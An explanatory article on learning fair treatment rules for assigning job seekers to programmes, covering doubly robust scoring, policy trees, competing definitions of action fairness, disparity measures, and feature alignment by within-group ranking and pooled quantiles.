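# Action Fairness in Treatment Assignment by Aligning Features Across Groups

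## How a treatment rule is learned from data

Public employment offices assign unemployed people to computer courses, vocational training, language courses, help with job search, or no programme at all. A treatment rule is a function that makes this assignment from a person's recorded features, such as age, education and past earnings. Economists and statisticians learn such rules from the records of earlier job seekers by searching for the rule under which people would have spent the most time in work. Much of the literature calls the rule a "policy" and the search "policy learning".

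A treatment rule learned from data can assign men and women, or citizens and foreigners, to programmes at very different rates. One remedy, feature alignment, transforms the features before the rule is learned so that each has the same distribution in every group. The aim is action fairness, which means that every group receives each treatment at the same rate. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) combines alignment with short decision trees and tests the combination on Swiss unemployment records.

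Employment services in several countries already use or debate algorithmic profiling of job seekers, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Using simulations based on Belgian records, *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) estimated that reassigning people to the programme with the highest predicted gain could raise time in employment by up to 20% over 30 months. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), which ran simulations on Swiss data from 2004 to 2018, found no improvement when the learned rule had to keep each programme at its observed size. Field evidence is rarer. In the related area of refugee placement, *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that algorithmic support for placement decisions raised employment after three years by 4.6 percentage points,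 compared with a rate of 44.8% in the control group.

### One observed outcome per person

A job seeker could attend either a vocational course or a computer course. Her potential outcomes, written $Y^d$ for treatment $d$, are the months she would spend in work after each course. The records contain only the outcome $Y$ of the treatment $D$ that she received. The other outcome is missing, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023, *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*). The records therefore can't show which course was better for her, so any answer has to come from comparing her with other people.

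Such comparisons are misleading when participants and non-participants differed from the start. Bearth and colleagues point out that people with strong prospects often find a job before a caseworker assigns them to a programme. These people then count as non-participants, which makes the programmes look worse than they are.

The distortion can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, as happened with data from GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The evaluators had randomised entry separately in each county, admitting between 50% and 86% of registrants, and earnings also differed between counties. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, pooled four counties and discarded the county labels. This confounded the data, but the true admission probabilities were still available to check the estimates. A simple difference in means put the programme's effect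 at $208 of extra income per quarter. Adjusting for the remaining recorded characteristics reduced it to $141, close to the $146 they obtained using the true admission probabilities.

Adjustment of this kind rests on two main assumptions. Let $X$ stand for all the features used in the adjustment.

- **Unconfoundedness**: among people with the same $X$, the treatment received is independent of the potential outcomes. It fails if caseworkers send the more motivated people to the computer course and nobody records motivation.
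- **Overlap**: whatever their features, people had at least some minimum probability of receiving each treatment. It fails if an office never sends native speakers to a course in the local language, because the records then contain nobody from whom to estimate the effect.

Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they usually can't check unconfoundedness. The GAIN comparison was possible only because there was an underlying experiment. The analysis also assumes that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome, which would be false if a thousand graduates of the same course competed for fifty jobs. Without these assumptions, an analyst can still compute everything that follows, but the results are predictions from past patterns, not reliable estimates of what a new rule would cause.

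### Two ways to score a treatment

A score is the estimated outcome of one person under one treatment, and each person gets one score per treatment. The simpler version is the estimated mean outcome among people with the same features who received that treatment:

$$\Gamma_d = \mu_d(X), \qquad \mu_d(X) = E[Y \mid D = d, X].$$

*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) calls the corresponding procedure "regress and compare". The procedure divides the records by treatment, fits one outcome model to each subset, and compares the models' predictions for every person. Any error in an outcome model directly affects the score.

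The doubly robust score adds a weighted correction:

$$\Gamma_d = \mu_d(X) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{D = d\}\,\bigl(Y - \mu_d(X)\bigr)}{e_d(X)}, \qquad e_d(X) = P(D = d \mid X).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{D=d\}$ equals one for the treatment the person received and zero for the others, so only the score of the received treatment changes. The propensity score $e_d(X)$ is the probability that someone with these features receives treatment $d$. Suppose the models predict that a woman will work for 16 months after a computer course and 15 after a vocational course. She took the computer course, as a quarter of similar people do, and then worked for 20 months. Her vocational score stays at 15, and her computer score becomes $16 + (20-16)/0.25 = 32$.

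A value of 32 is impossible in a follow-up of 31 months and useless as a forecast for this one person. Dividing by 0.25 makes her also represent the three similar people who did not take the course. Over many people, the corrections average out to zero if the outcome model is right, and they remove its error if it is wrong but the propensities are right. The method is called doubly robust because the average is accurate in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model is accurate.

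Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, derived a guarantee for this approach when there are more than two treatments. The shortfall of the learned rule against the best available one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, even if the errors of the two underlying models shrink only at the slower rate $1/n^{1/4}$. For methods that use propensity weights alone, only the slower rate is guaranteed. The result requires cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the data into folds and computes each person's score from models fitted without that person's fold.

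Theory favours the doubly robust score, but Bearth and colleagues used the simple estimated mean, citing simulations in which trees learned from it did better. The choice matters little for fairness because alignment changes the features after the scores are computed.

### Policy value and the search for a tree

The policy value of a rule is the average outcome expected if everyone were treated as the rule says. Write $\pi$ for the rule and $A$ for the features it may use. Then

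$$V(\pi) = E\Bigl[\sum_d \mathbf{1}\{\pi(A) = d\}\,\Gamma_d\Bigr].$$

In a sample, this means averaging each person's score for the treatment that the rule assigns them. Learning the rule means choosing, from a class of permitted rules $\Pi$, the one with the highest value: $\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)$. Regret, which Zhou and colleagues bounded, is the gap in true value between the best rule in the class and the rule an analyst learns. Opocher (2026) cautions in *Producing Policy Recommendations* that such bounds describe how a procedure does on average over possible samples, so they don't guarantee the performance of the rule learned from one particular sample. Opocher also cautions that the bounds normally assume that the people in the records come from the same population as the people the rule will be applied to.

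If a rule can take any form and use every feature, the best rule gives each person the treatment with the highest score for them. Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024), in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, note that this rule is easy to compute but hard to explain, which may put policymakers off. The usual compromise is a policy tree, a short decision tree whose splits maximise policy value and which a caseworker can follow by hand.

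An invented example with four job seekers shows how the search works. The scores are months in work.

| Person | Age | Degree | Past earnings | Vocational course | Computer course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | yes | high | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 30 | no | low | 17 | 14 |
| 3 | 50 | yes | low | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | no | low | 12 | 15 |

A tree with a single split assigns each side whichever course has the higher total there. Splitting on age yields 61 months for the four people together, splitting on degree 60, and splitting on past earnings 64. A greedy procedure, the kind that builds most ordinary decision trees, would fix past earnings as the top split and move on to the next level. Person 1 is then alone on one side, and no further split of the other three raises the total above 64.

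An exhaustive search builds the full tree under every possible first split before comparing them. With age at the top and degree below it on both sides, younger people with a degree and older people without one go to the computer course, and the other two groups go to the vocational course. Everyone gets the course that is better for them, and the total is 67. Age looked worse than past earnings as a single split, but it is the better first split for a tree two levels deep.

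Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, write the search as a short recursion. Let $R_k(N)$ be the highest total score that a tree of depth $k$ can reach for a set of people $N$. Then

$$R_0(N) = \max_d \sum_{i \in N} \Gamma_{i,d}, \qquad R_k(N) = \max_s \bigl[R_{k-1}(N_{\text{left}}) + R_{k-1}(N_{\text{right}})\bigr],$$

where $s$ runs over every feature and every cut-off. At depth zero everyone gets the same treatment. At each further level the search tries all splits and adds up the best that each side can do. The cost climbs steeply with depth. For 2,000 people, ten continuous features and three treatments, the standard software needed about four seconds at depth two and 12 hours at depth three. Cussens and colleagues cut the 12 hours to 14 minutes, mainly by skipping splits that provably cannot beat the best tree found so far.

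Shallow trees often perform almost as well as unrestricted rules. In the GAIN data, Athey and Wager estimated the improvement over random assignment, net of programme costs, at $65 per quarter for a tree of depth one, $98 for a tree of depth two, and $95 for an unrestricted rule, with standard errors of about $26. The Belgian tree did worse, keeping about 70% of the gain from unrestricted reassignment. Such estimates are meaningful only for people left out of the search, because an exhaustive search also fits noise in the scores. Bodory and colleagues therefore fit the outcome models on 40% of the data, learn the tree on another 40%, and evaluate it on the remaining 20%.

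### Three sets of variables

The formulas above keep $X$ and $A$ apart, and fairness adds one more set.

- $X$ contains everything used to estimate the scores, sensitive attributes included.
- $A$ contains the decision-relevant features, the ones the rule may use.
- $S$ contains the sensitive attributes, such as gender or nationality, which should not determine who gets which treatment.

Athey and Wager used race and gender to estimate the scores in the GAIN data, but dropped them before searching for the tree because the law does not allow an office to allocate places by them. The scores needed race because 81% of white registrants in the pooled data had been admitted to the programme, against 76% of the others, and among people not admitted the white registrants earned more. An analyst who left race out of $X$ could therefore credit the programme with part of an earnings gap that existed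 anyway.

### How maximising employment separates the groups

Bearth and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which women benefit more from vocational training and men benefit more from computer courses. A rule that maximises expected employment then sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses.

In an invented example, half of the job seekers are women. Women average 18 months in work after the vocational course and 15 after the computer course, while men average 14 and 17. Sending everyone to either course gives a policy value of 16. Splitting by gender gives 17.5, and the search will find that split if gender is available. Policy value is an average of outcomes that does not include the rate at which each group receives each course, so it has no penalty for separating the groups completely.

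Removing gender from $A$ weakens the effect but does not end it. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men used to work part-time, and that part-time work does not itself affect which course helps. Former part-timers are then mostly women, and they average 17.2 months after the vocational course and 15.4 after the computer course. For former full-timers the figures are 14.8 and 16.6. The best rule now splits on part-time work and sends 80% of the women but only 20% of the men to the vocational course, for a policy value of 16.9. Part-time work has become a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute, and the search selects it because of that information. Frauen and colleagues give the same warning about only omitting the sensitive attribute. In the Swiss records, a tree without gender and nationality still assigned courses unevenly.

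### Where an office can intervene

The fairness literature sorts remedies by the stage at which they act. After learning (post-processing), an office can change some of the finished rule's assignments, for example by moving people between courses until the group rates match. During learning (in-processing), it can impose a fairness constraint, a limit on group disparity that every candidate rule must satisfy. This changes the optimisation problem but leaves the data as they were. Zhou and colleagues observe that the class $\Pi$ can include such limits in the same way as it includes a budget.

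In pre-processing, the office changes the data before learning and leaves the optimisation alone. Feature alignment is a form of pre-processing, but it comes after the first of two estimation steps. Bearth and colleagues first estimate the scores from the original $X$, including gender and nationality, and then transform the features in $A$, the scores, or both. The tree search runs on the transformed data with its code unchanged.

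## What action fairness requires and how it is measured

Bearth and colleagues define action fairness as equal treatment rates across groups. Other authors use the term for conditions that a rule can meet even when it assigns men and women to courses at very different rates.

### Conditions that share the name

Write $D^\pi = \pi(A)$ for the treatment that a rule $\pi$ assigns. Bearth and colleagues call the rule action fair if

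$$D^\pi \perp S,$$

meaning that the assigned treatment is statistically independent of the sensitive attributes. Someone who knew only which course a job seeker attended could then infer nothing about her gender. The condition applies only to the assignments, so a rule may use gender to produce them. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, adopt the same condition for any number of treatments. They derive it from a principle of equal treatment, under which access to social and economic opportunities should not depend on attributes such as sex or race.

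The term "action fairness" comes from Frauen and colleagues, whose stricter definition requires that the treatment be independent of $S$ and that the rule not use $S$. They describe the aim informally as giving the same treatment to people who differ in their sensitive attributes but are otherwise equal. That description rules out using $S$, but it does not guarantee equal treatment rates, because men and women may differ in their other characteristics.

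Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, turn the informal description into a definition of its own. People with the same other features $x$ must have the same probability of each treatment $a$, whatever their group:

$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \pi(a \mid s', x).$$

Any rule that leaves out the sensitive attribute satisfies this condition, which they call equal opportunity. Bearth and colleagues use that phrase for equal group rates.

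Bian and colleagues also give a counterfactual version, which compares a person with herself as a member of the other group. In their example, a woman called Nancy scored 59 in an admission test and would have scored 50 if she had been a man. The counterfactual version requires her chance of admission to equal that of a man with 50 points. Nobody can observe the score that Nancy would have had, so a model has to supply it. Bian and colleagues assume that each feature is a group average $\theta(s)$ plus a personal deviation, and that the deviation would stay the same in the other group:

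$$x' = x - \theta(s) + \theta(s').$$

### Three rules for ten job seekers

Suppose five men earned 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand francs before they lost their jobs, and five women earned 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55 thousand. An office sends everyone who earned 35 thousand or less to vocational training and everyone else to a computer course. One man (20% of the men) and three women (60% of the women) go to vocational training.

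The office did not use gender, and the man and the woman who each earned 30 thousand attend the same course. The rule therefore fully meets the equal-opportunity condition of Bian and colleagues, although the rates differ by a factor of three. It fails their counterfactual version because five of the ten people would switch courses if their gender were different. Men earned 50 thousand on average and women 34 thousand, so the model subtracts 16 thousand from each man's earnings and adds 16 thousand to each woman's. The man who earned 50 thousand would have earned 34 thousand as a woman and gone to vocational training instead of the computer course.

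Two other rules, which also fill four vocational places, give different results.

| Who goes to vocational training | Men | Women | Same features, same course | Equal rates | Both (Frauen and colleagues) | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who earned up to 35 | 20% | 60% | yes | no | no | no |
| Men up to 45, women up to 29 | 40% | 40% | no | yes | no | yes |
| Anyone who earned 30 to 40 | 40% | 40% | yes | yes | yes | no |

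Separate cut-offs equalise the rates, but a man who earned 30 thousand now goes to vocational training and a woman who earned the same goes to the computer course. The final rule that Bearth and colleagues get from feature alignment also has separate cut-offs for each group, so it can be action fair by their definition but not by that of Frauen and colleagues.

The band from 30 to 40 thousand satisfies both of Frauen and colleagues' requirements, but only by leaving out the two women with the lowest earnings. The only apparent reason to choose it is that the numbers match. With a single earnings cut-off for everyone, the only way to equalise the rates for these ten people is to send them all to the same course, which would also pass every other test in the table.

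The counterfactual version does not guarantee equal rates either. If the office raises the separate cut-offs by 12, to 57 for men and 41 for women, every person still gets the same course as their counterfactual self. But three of the five men and four of the five women now go to vocational training, because shifting everyone by the difference in averages does not make the two distributions match.

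### The size of the gap

Chen and colleagues measure departures from equal rates with the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in rates over all treatments $k$ and halves the sum:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|P(D^\pi = k \mid S=1) - P(D^\pi = k \mid S=0)\bigr|.$$

For the 35-thousand cut-off this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.6-0.2| + |0.4-0.8|) = 0.40$, so the office would have to move at least 40% of the women to a different course to match the men's rates. A value of 1 would mean that the two groups had no course in common.

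This formula compares two groups. Bearth and colleagues have four, formed by gender and nationality, and use Cramér's V, which works for any number of groups and treatments:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(C-1)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $C$ is the number of groups or the number of treatments, whichever is smaller. The statistic $\chi^2$ compares the actual counts with those expected under equal rates. With equal rates, two men and two women among the ten job seekers would be in vocational training, and three of each would be in the computer course. Each actual count is off by one, so $\chi^2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 = 1.67$ and $V = \sqrt{1.67/10} = 0.41$.

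The two measures nearly agree here because the groups are the same size. If women were a tenth of the job seekers and the rates stayed at 20% and 60%, the total variation distance would still be 0.40, but Cramér's V would fall to 0.28. V can therefore be low even when a large gap affects a small group.

Both measures are also small when a programme is rare. If 1% of men and 3% of women attend one course and everyone else attends another, the total variation distance is only 0.02, even though women are three times as likely to attend the first. A ratio shows this difference better. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the best-known example, the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US employment guidelines. An employer may face a discrimination claim if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. They report that vendors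 of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard limit.

A measure's usefulness depends on the definition of fairness behind it. For their equal-opportunity condition, Bian and colleagues compare the probability of treatment each person would have as a man and as a woman with the same features, then average the squared differences. The 35-thousand cut-off scores exactly zero on this measure but 0.41 on Cramér's V.

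### Evidence that a gap is real

Ten people are too few to show that a rule would generally assign men and women to vocational places at different rates. If the office had drawn lots for the four places, a gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 60% would have occurred 52% of the time. A significance test can account for this uncertainty, but finding no significant gap is not evidence that the rates are equal, because the sample may simply be too small.

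Bearth and colleagues therefore also report a Bayes factor, which can favour either side:

$$BF = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{each group has its own rates})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{all groups have the same rates})}.$$

Neither hypothesis fixes the rates, so each probability is an average over all the rates that its hypothesis allows. On the logarithmic scale that Bearth and colleagues use, zero means no evidence either way. They treat values above 2 as strong evidence that treatment depends on the group and values below −2 as strong evidence that it does not.

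If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for the ten job seekers is 1.28. Its natural logarithm is 0.25, which is almost no evidence of a difference. For 50 men and 50 women with the same rates of 20% and 60%, the factor is about 1,100 and its logarithm 7.0, while Cramér's V is still 0.41. Evidence for equality builds up more slowly. If exactly 40% of each group of 50 went to vocational training, the logarithm would be only −1.4. In a sample of many thousands, even a small gap can produce a large Bayes factor, so an analyst needs V to judge whether the gap matters.

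### The argument from equal access

Bearth and colleagues defend equal rates as a way of giving every group the same chance of receiving a treatment. They consider the criterion most relevant when the treatment's effect has the same sign in all groups, even if its size differs. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The treatment benefits people in every group.
2. Some people will have to go without it.
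3. Belonging to a particular group gives nobody a stronger claim to it.
4. Differences between the groups in the permitted features do not give either group a stronger claim.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends equal rates when one decision is preferable to the other and no other considerations are relevant.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Without it, the argument supports only the equal-opportunity condition of Bian and colleagues, which forbids a rule from treating a man and a woman with the same earnings differently. An office could say that it sent more women to vocational training because they had earned less and low earners need it more. Anyone who still insists on 40% for each group has to explain why the earnings gap doesn't justify different rates. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) similarly notes that equal rates implicitly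 assume no intrinsic differences between the groups.

Hertweck and colleagues examine two reasons for disregarding such a gap. The feature may measure the groups differently. For instance, if employers paid women less for the same work, past earnings would understate women's skills. Or the feature may be accurate but reflect an injustice, for example if women had fewer chances to acquire the skills. What counts as an injustice depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that the people affected are not responsible for. Rawls accepted some inequalities that stem from natural talent, provided that they do not reflect social class at birth and that the institutions behind them work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to argue that knowing whether the differences in the features are just is not enough to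 decide whether rates should be equal.

A past injustice can also be a reason to give a group more than an equal share of training places. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a genetic disease that is more common in one population, where it seems just to spend more on check-ups for that population. Job training is often more like the check-ups than like a job offer, because its purpose is to help disadvantaged people. If discrimination lowered women's earnings and vocational training would help them catch up, training 60% of women and 20% of men might be fairer than training 40% of each.

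### Treatments that help one group and harm another

The first premise fails for some programmes. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses that teach only the local language. Native speakers learn nothing useful there and may stay unemployed longer, so assigning equal shares of natives and foreigners to them makes little sense.

Suppose an office has 100 places on a course, to divide among 700 native speakers and 300 people who are still learning the language. Each native speaker who takes the course loses two months of work, and each learner gains three. If the office fills the places by admitting both groups at the same rate, 70 native speakers and 30 learners take the course, for a net loss of 50 months. Giving all the places to learners would gain 300 months. If the office may leave places empty, the best rule with equal rates is to admit no one, so the learners miss a course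 that would have helped them.

Equal rates can also harm a minority. In a toy example by Frauen and colleagues, a lender decides who gets a student loan. The outcome is 1 if a student's salary is expected to rise, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. Men outnumber women four to one, and half of each group has high grades. A loan raises the outcome from 0 to 1 for men with high grades and lowers it from 1 to −1 for women with high grades. Students with low grades do worse with a loan, whatever their gender. An unrestricted rule lends only to men with high grades.

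The best action-fair rule lends to everyone with high grades. It does not use gender and it gives loans to half of each group, so it satisfies even the strict definition. Men do as well as before, but the average outcome for women drops from 1 to 0. The rule still maximises the overall average under the fairness condition because the men who gain outnumber the women who lose four to one.

Whether a treatment's effects have the same sign in both groups also depends on what it is compared with. Bearth and colleagues defend equal rates in a case where natives benefit much more than foreigners from vocational training, and foreigners benefit more than natives from language courses. Both programmes may help both groups compared with no programme, but the better of the two may still differ between groups.

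The earlier example of women who do better after vocational training and men who do better after a computer course has the same structure. Suppose that everyone would work for only 12 months without a course. Both courses then help both groups, and a rule that sends all women to vocational training and all men to the computer course still trains everyone. If the office has no other useful information, assigning women and men to each course at the same rate lowers the overall average of months in work, and neither group does better than before. The argument from equal access is weak here, unless one of the courses has an advantage that months in work don't measure, such as better pay.

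### Equal rates for the wrong people

Equal rates also don't determine which members of each group receive a treatment. For this reason, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt et al., 2011) argues against using statistical parity, the equivalent condition for classification, as a general definition of fairness. In its example, one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the other group does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent among economics graduates can hire both groups at equal rates and still pick the less talented members of one. The employer makes this mistake by ignoring group membership, since the same degree indicates more talent in one group than in the other.

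In their next example, a decision maker acts in bad faith by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a group and later citing those members' poor results as a reason to exclude the group. An employment office could do the same by filling a computer course with the men who would gain most and the women who would gain least. A rule that maximises policy value could unintentionally produce a similar pattern if a feature such as past earnings predicts the benefit of a course for men but not for women.

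Dwork and colleagues also point out that parity for a group does not imply parity within it. Suppose an office has 100 people in each of four groups and sends 60 Swiss men, 20 Swiss women, 20 foreign men and 60 foreign women to vocational training. The rate is 40% for men, for women, for the Swiss and for foreigners, yet foreign women are three times as likely to go as Swiss women. Bearth and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring independence from gender and nationality together. It can still arise for any characteristic the office leaves out of $S$, such as disability.

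Although these examples show that equal rates are not enough, Dwork and colleagues say that equal rates are sometimes desirable because they neutralise proxies. Their own principle is that a decision maker should treat similar people similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are for the task. When two groups differ so much that this principle would produce unequal rates, they suggest enforcing equal rates and applying the principle strictly only within each group. They connect this to one rationale for affirmative action, which is that unequal access to resources may have held back people's potential, so it makes sense to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest members of the other.

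### Equal rates among comparable people

The usual repair for cases like the language course is to require equal rates only among people who are alike in certain respects. If $M$ stands for the materially relevant features, the condition becomes

$$D^\pi \perp S \mid M.$$

Bearth and colleagues mention this version but do not include it in their method. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls it conditional statistical parity and prefers it whenever factors other than group membership are relevant to the decision. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) calls the features in $M$ "fair variables".

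Suppose an office has 100 citizens and 100 foreigners, and 10 of the citizens and 60 of the foreigners speak the local language poorly. The office sends half of the poor speakers in each group to a language course and nobody else. It therefore sends 5% of all citizens and 30% of all foreigners, so the rule fails the unconditional test. The rule passes the conditional test because language skills account for the whole difference.

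Bearth and colleagues describe the conditional version as less restrictive, but it also rules out some assignments that unconditional independence allows. For example, if the office sends 10 citizens and 10 foreigners to the course, all poor speakers, the overall rates are equal. But every citizen who needs the course gets a place, while one in six of the foreigners who need it do.

The choice of $M$ determines how demanding the condition is. If $M$ is empty, the condition is the same as equal rates. If $M$ contains every feature that the rule may use, any rule that leaves out gender satisfies the condition. The 35-thousand cut-off would then count as fair, since everyone with the same earnings goes to the same course. Conditional parity thus covers the whole range from Bearth and colleagues' definition to Bian and colleagues' equal-opportunity condition, and the dispute becomes one about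 which features belong in $M$.

Knowing that a feature predicts benefit isn't enough to settle that dispute. Part-time work, the proxy in the earlier example, predicted which course would help only because most part-timers were women. An analyst can detect this by checking whether a feature still predicts the benefit of a course among people of the same gender. Language skills would pass this check, and past earnings might too. But someone who attributes the earnings gap to discrimination could still object to using earnings to justify unequal rates, and an analyst can't resolve that objection with data.

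It is also unclear who should decide. Dwork and colleagues, who face the same question about their measure of similarity, suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Bearth and colleagues let the decision maker choose the sensitive attributes and the fairness criterion, and say that both should fit the task. Because their method is designed for unconditional independence, it is meant to remove the whole association between a feature and the group, including any part that an office might consider relevant.

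## How one feature is aligned across groups

### Why deleting gender and nationality is not enough

As the example of part-time work showed, deleting the sensitive attributes does not equalise treatment rates if proxies remain. US law has dealt with this problem since the Supreme Court decided Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. Duke Power had selected staff by intelligence test scores and high school diplomas. As Feldman, Friedler and colleagues recount in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), the company had to stop because both requirements were largely correlated with race, even if it never based a decision on race.

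Feldman and colleagues test for proxies by trying to predict the group from the remaining features. The best possible prediction depends on how much the groups overlap, according to del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*. For two groups,

$$\text{lowest error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - d_{TV}).$$

The error is the average of the two groups' error rates. The distance $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance from the previous section, applied to feature values instead of treatments.

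Among the ten job seekers in that section, earnings of 30 and 40 thousand francs occur once in each group, and every other value reveals the person's gender. The distance is therefore 0.6, and someone who knows only the earnings can correctly guess the gender of eight of the ten.

The same distance limits the gap in treatment rates that a rule can produce between the groups, because a rule can only sort people by the values it uses. For these earnings the limit is 60 percentage points, and the 35-thousand cut-off produced a gap of 40. In the part-time example the limit is also 60 points, and the rule that maximised employment reached it.

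In the Swiss records, Bearth and colleagues found that deleting gender and nationality lowered Cramér's V from 0.459 to 0.266. But when they instead maximised employment in the second year or in the last twelve months of the follow-up, the tree without the sensitive attributes was less fair than the tree with them. They attribute this to proxies. A short tree has only a few splits, so a search that can't use gender may split on other features that separate the groups even more.

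Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, report a similar failure with criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict re-arrest within two years without race as an input. Among people who were not re-arrested, the model wrongly predicted re-arrest for 24% of African Americans, 13% of Caucasians and 12% of Hispanics.

A stricter approach is to keep only features that are unrelated to the group. This works, but it may leave very few features. Johndrow and Lum had six: sex, age, the number of prior offences as an adult, and three counts of juvenile charges. All six were associated with race, with p-values below one in a million, so none would have been left for prediction. In the Swiss data, age, degree and past earnings all differed noticeably between the four groups. An office that dropped all three could only send everyone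 to the same course or assign courses at random.

### Why independent features give equal rates

Feature alignment keeps the features but changes their values. It relies on a short lemma. Write $\tilde A$ for the features after the change. If

$$\tilde A \perp S,$$

then $\pi(\tilde A) \perp S$ for every rule $\pi$ that uses only $\tilde A$.

To see why, think of a rule as a map that divides all possible feature values into regions, one for each treatment. Let $R_d$ be the region whose members get treatment $d$. The share of women who get this treatment is the share of women whose features lie in $R_d$. If the features have the same distribution in every group, then $R_d$ contains the same share of every group:

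$$P(\pi(\tilde A) = d \mid S = s) = P(\tilde A \in R_d \mid S = s) = P(\tilde A \in R_d).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s$, which is what action fairness requires. The argument holds for any scores, tree depth or search method. Johndrow and Lum see a practical advantage, since an agency could transform a dataset once and release it to several organisations, and all their models would satisfy the criterion, however they were built.

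The condition is sufficient for equal rates but not necessary. The earnings band from 30 to 40 thousand in the previous section gave equal rates without it, but only by luck, and a slightly different band would not have.

*OT-FairBoost* (2026), which reviews methods of this kind, warns that they do not in general guarantee fairness for every model trained on the transformed data. This is consistent with the lemma, which has demanding conditions. The independence must be joint, so that combinations of features are equally common in every group. It must also hold among the people to whom the office applies the rule, not just in the old records. The lemma covers only equal treatment rates, not other criteria such as equal error rates. With a single feature, joint and separate independence are the same, so the rest of this section considers one feature at a time.

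### Ranking within the group, then reading off the pooled value

Bearth and colleagues align a feature in two steps, taken from Johndrow and Lum:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, as a number between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest).
2. Replace the person's value with the value at that rank in the whole population.

As a formula,

$$\tilde A = F_A^{-1}\bigl(F_{A \mid S}(A, S)\bigr).$$

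The inner function $F_{A \mid S}$, the distribution function within the group, turns a value into a rank. The outer function $F_A^{-1}$, the quantile function of the pooled population, turns that rank back into a value. Bearth and colleagues call the procedure "MQ-adjustment", after the marginal quantile function in the second step.

The first step removes the group information. In every group, a tenth of the members rank in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on, so a rank of 0.3 is equally common among men and women. The second step can't restore the information because it applies the same function to everyone.

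With real data the office has to estimate both functions. Bearth and colleagues compute the rank of person $i$ in a group of $n_s$ people as

$$p_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{n_s - 1}.$$

They then sort all $N$ people in the population and take the value at position $1 + (N-1)\,p_i$, interpolating if the position is not a whole number.

In the example, the pooled earnings in order are 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70 thousand. The woman who earned 40 thousand ranks fourth among five, so $p = 3/4$. Her position in the pooled list is $1 + 9 \times 0.75 = 7.75$, which is three quarters of the way from the seventh value, 50, to the eighth, 55, so her aligned earnings are 53.75 thousand. The man who earned 60 thousand also ranks fourth in his group and gets the same value.

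| Rank in group | $p$ | Man earned | Woman earned | Position in pooled list | Aligned earnings of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 40 | 25 | 3.25 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 5.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 53.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 70 | 55 | 10 | 70 |

With a cut-off of 35 on the aligned earnings, the two lowest-ranked men and the two lowest-ranked women go to vocational training, which is 40% of each group. With the same cut-off on the original earnings, 20% of the men and 60% of the women go. Any other cut-off on the aligned earnings, or any band between two cut-offs, also selects the same share of each group.

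The match is exact here because the groups are the same size. With five men and four women, the men's rate could only be a multiple of 20% and the women's a multiple of 25%, so a cut-off could equalise them only by sending everyone to the same course. In groups of several thousand this discrepancy is negligible. In a small group, one woman with unusual earnings can also shift the aligned values considerably, because the formula always gives the highest-ranked member of a group the highest value in the population.

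An office that protects several attributes must rank people within each combination of them. For gender and nationality that means four groups, and every further yes/no attribute doubles the number. In a US dataset of about 49,000 people, Feldman and colleagues found that aligning features by gender and race together reduced predictive performance about as much as aligning them by only one of the two, whichever caused the larger drop. They suspect the size of the dataset helped, because even the smallest group was large.

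### What the transformation keeps and what it removes

Alignment preserves the order within each group. If one woman earned more than another before alignment, her aligned income is still higher. Feldman and colleagues argue that this allows an algorithm to keep choosing stronger candidates over weaker ones. They compare the method to a Texas law under which the University of Texas admits the top ten percent of every high school class, so that students compete with their classmates rather than with students at other schools.

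Alignment also approximately preserves the pooled distribution, so a given cut-off fills about the same number of places as before. In the example, four people go to vocational training under the 35-thousand cut-off both before and after alignment. Average earnings rise slightly, from 42 to 42.75 thousand, but this error shrinks as the groups grow.

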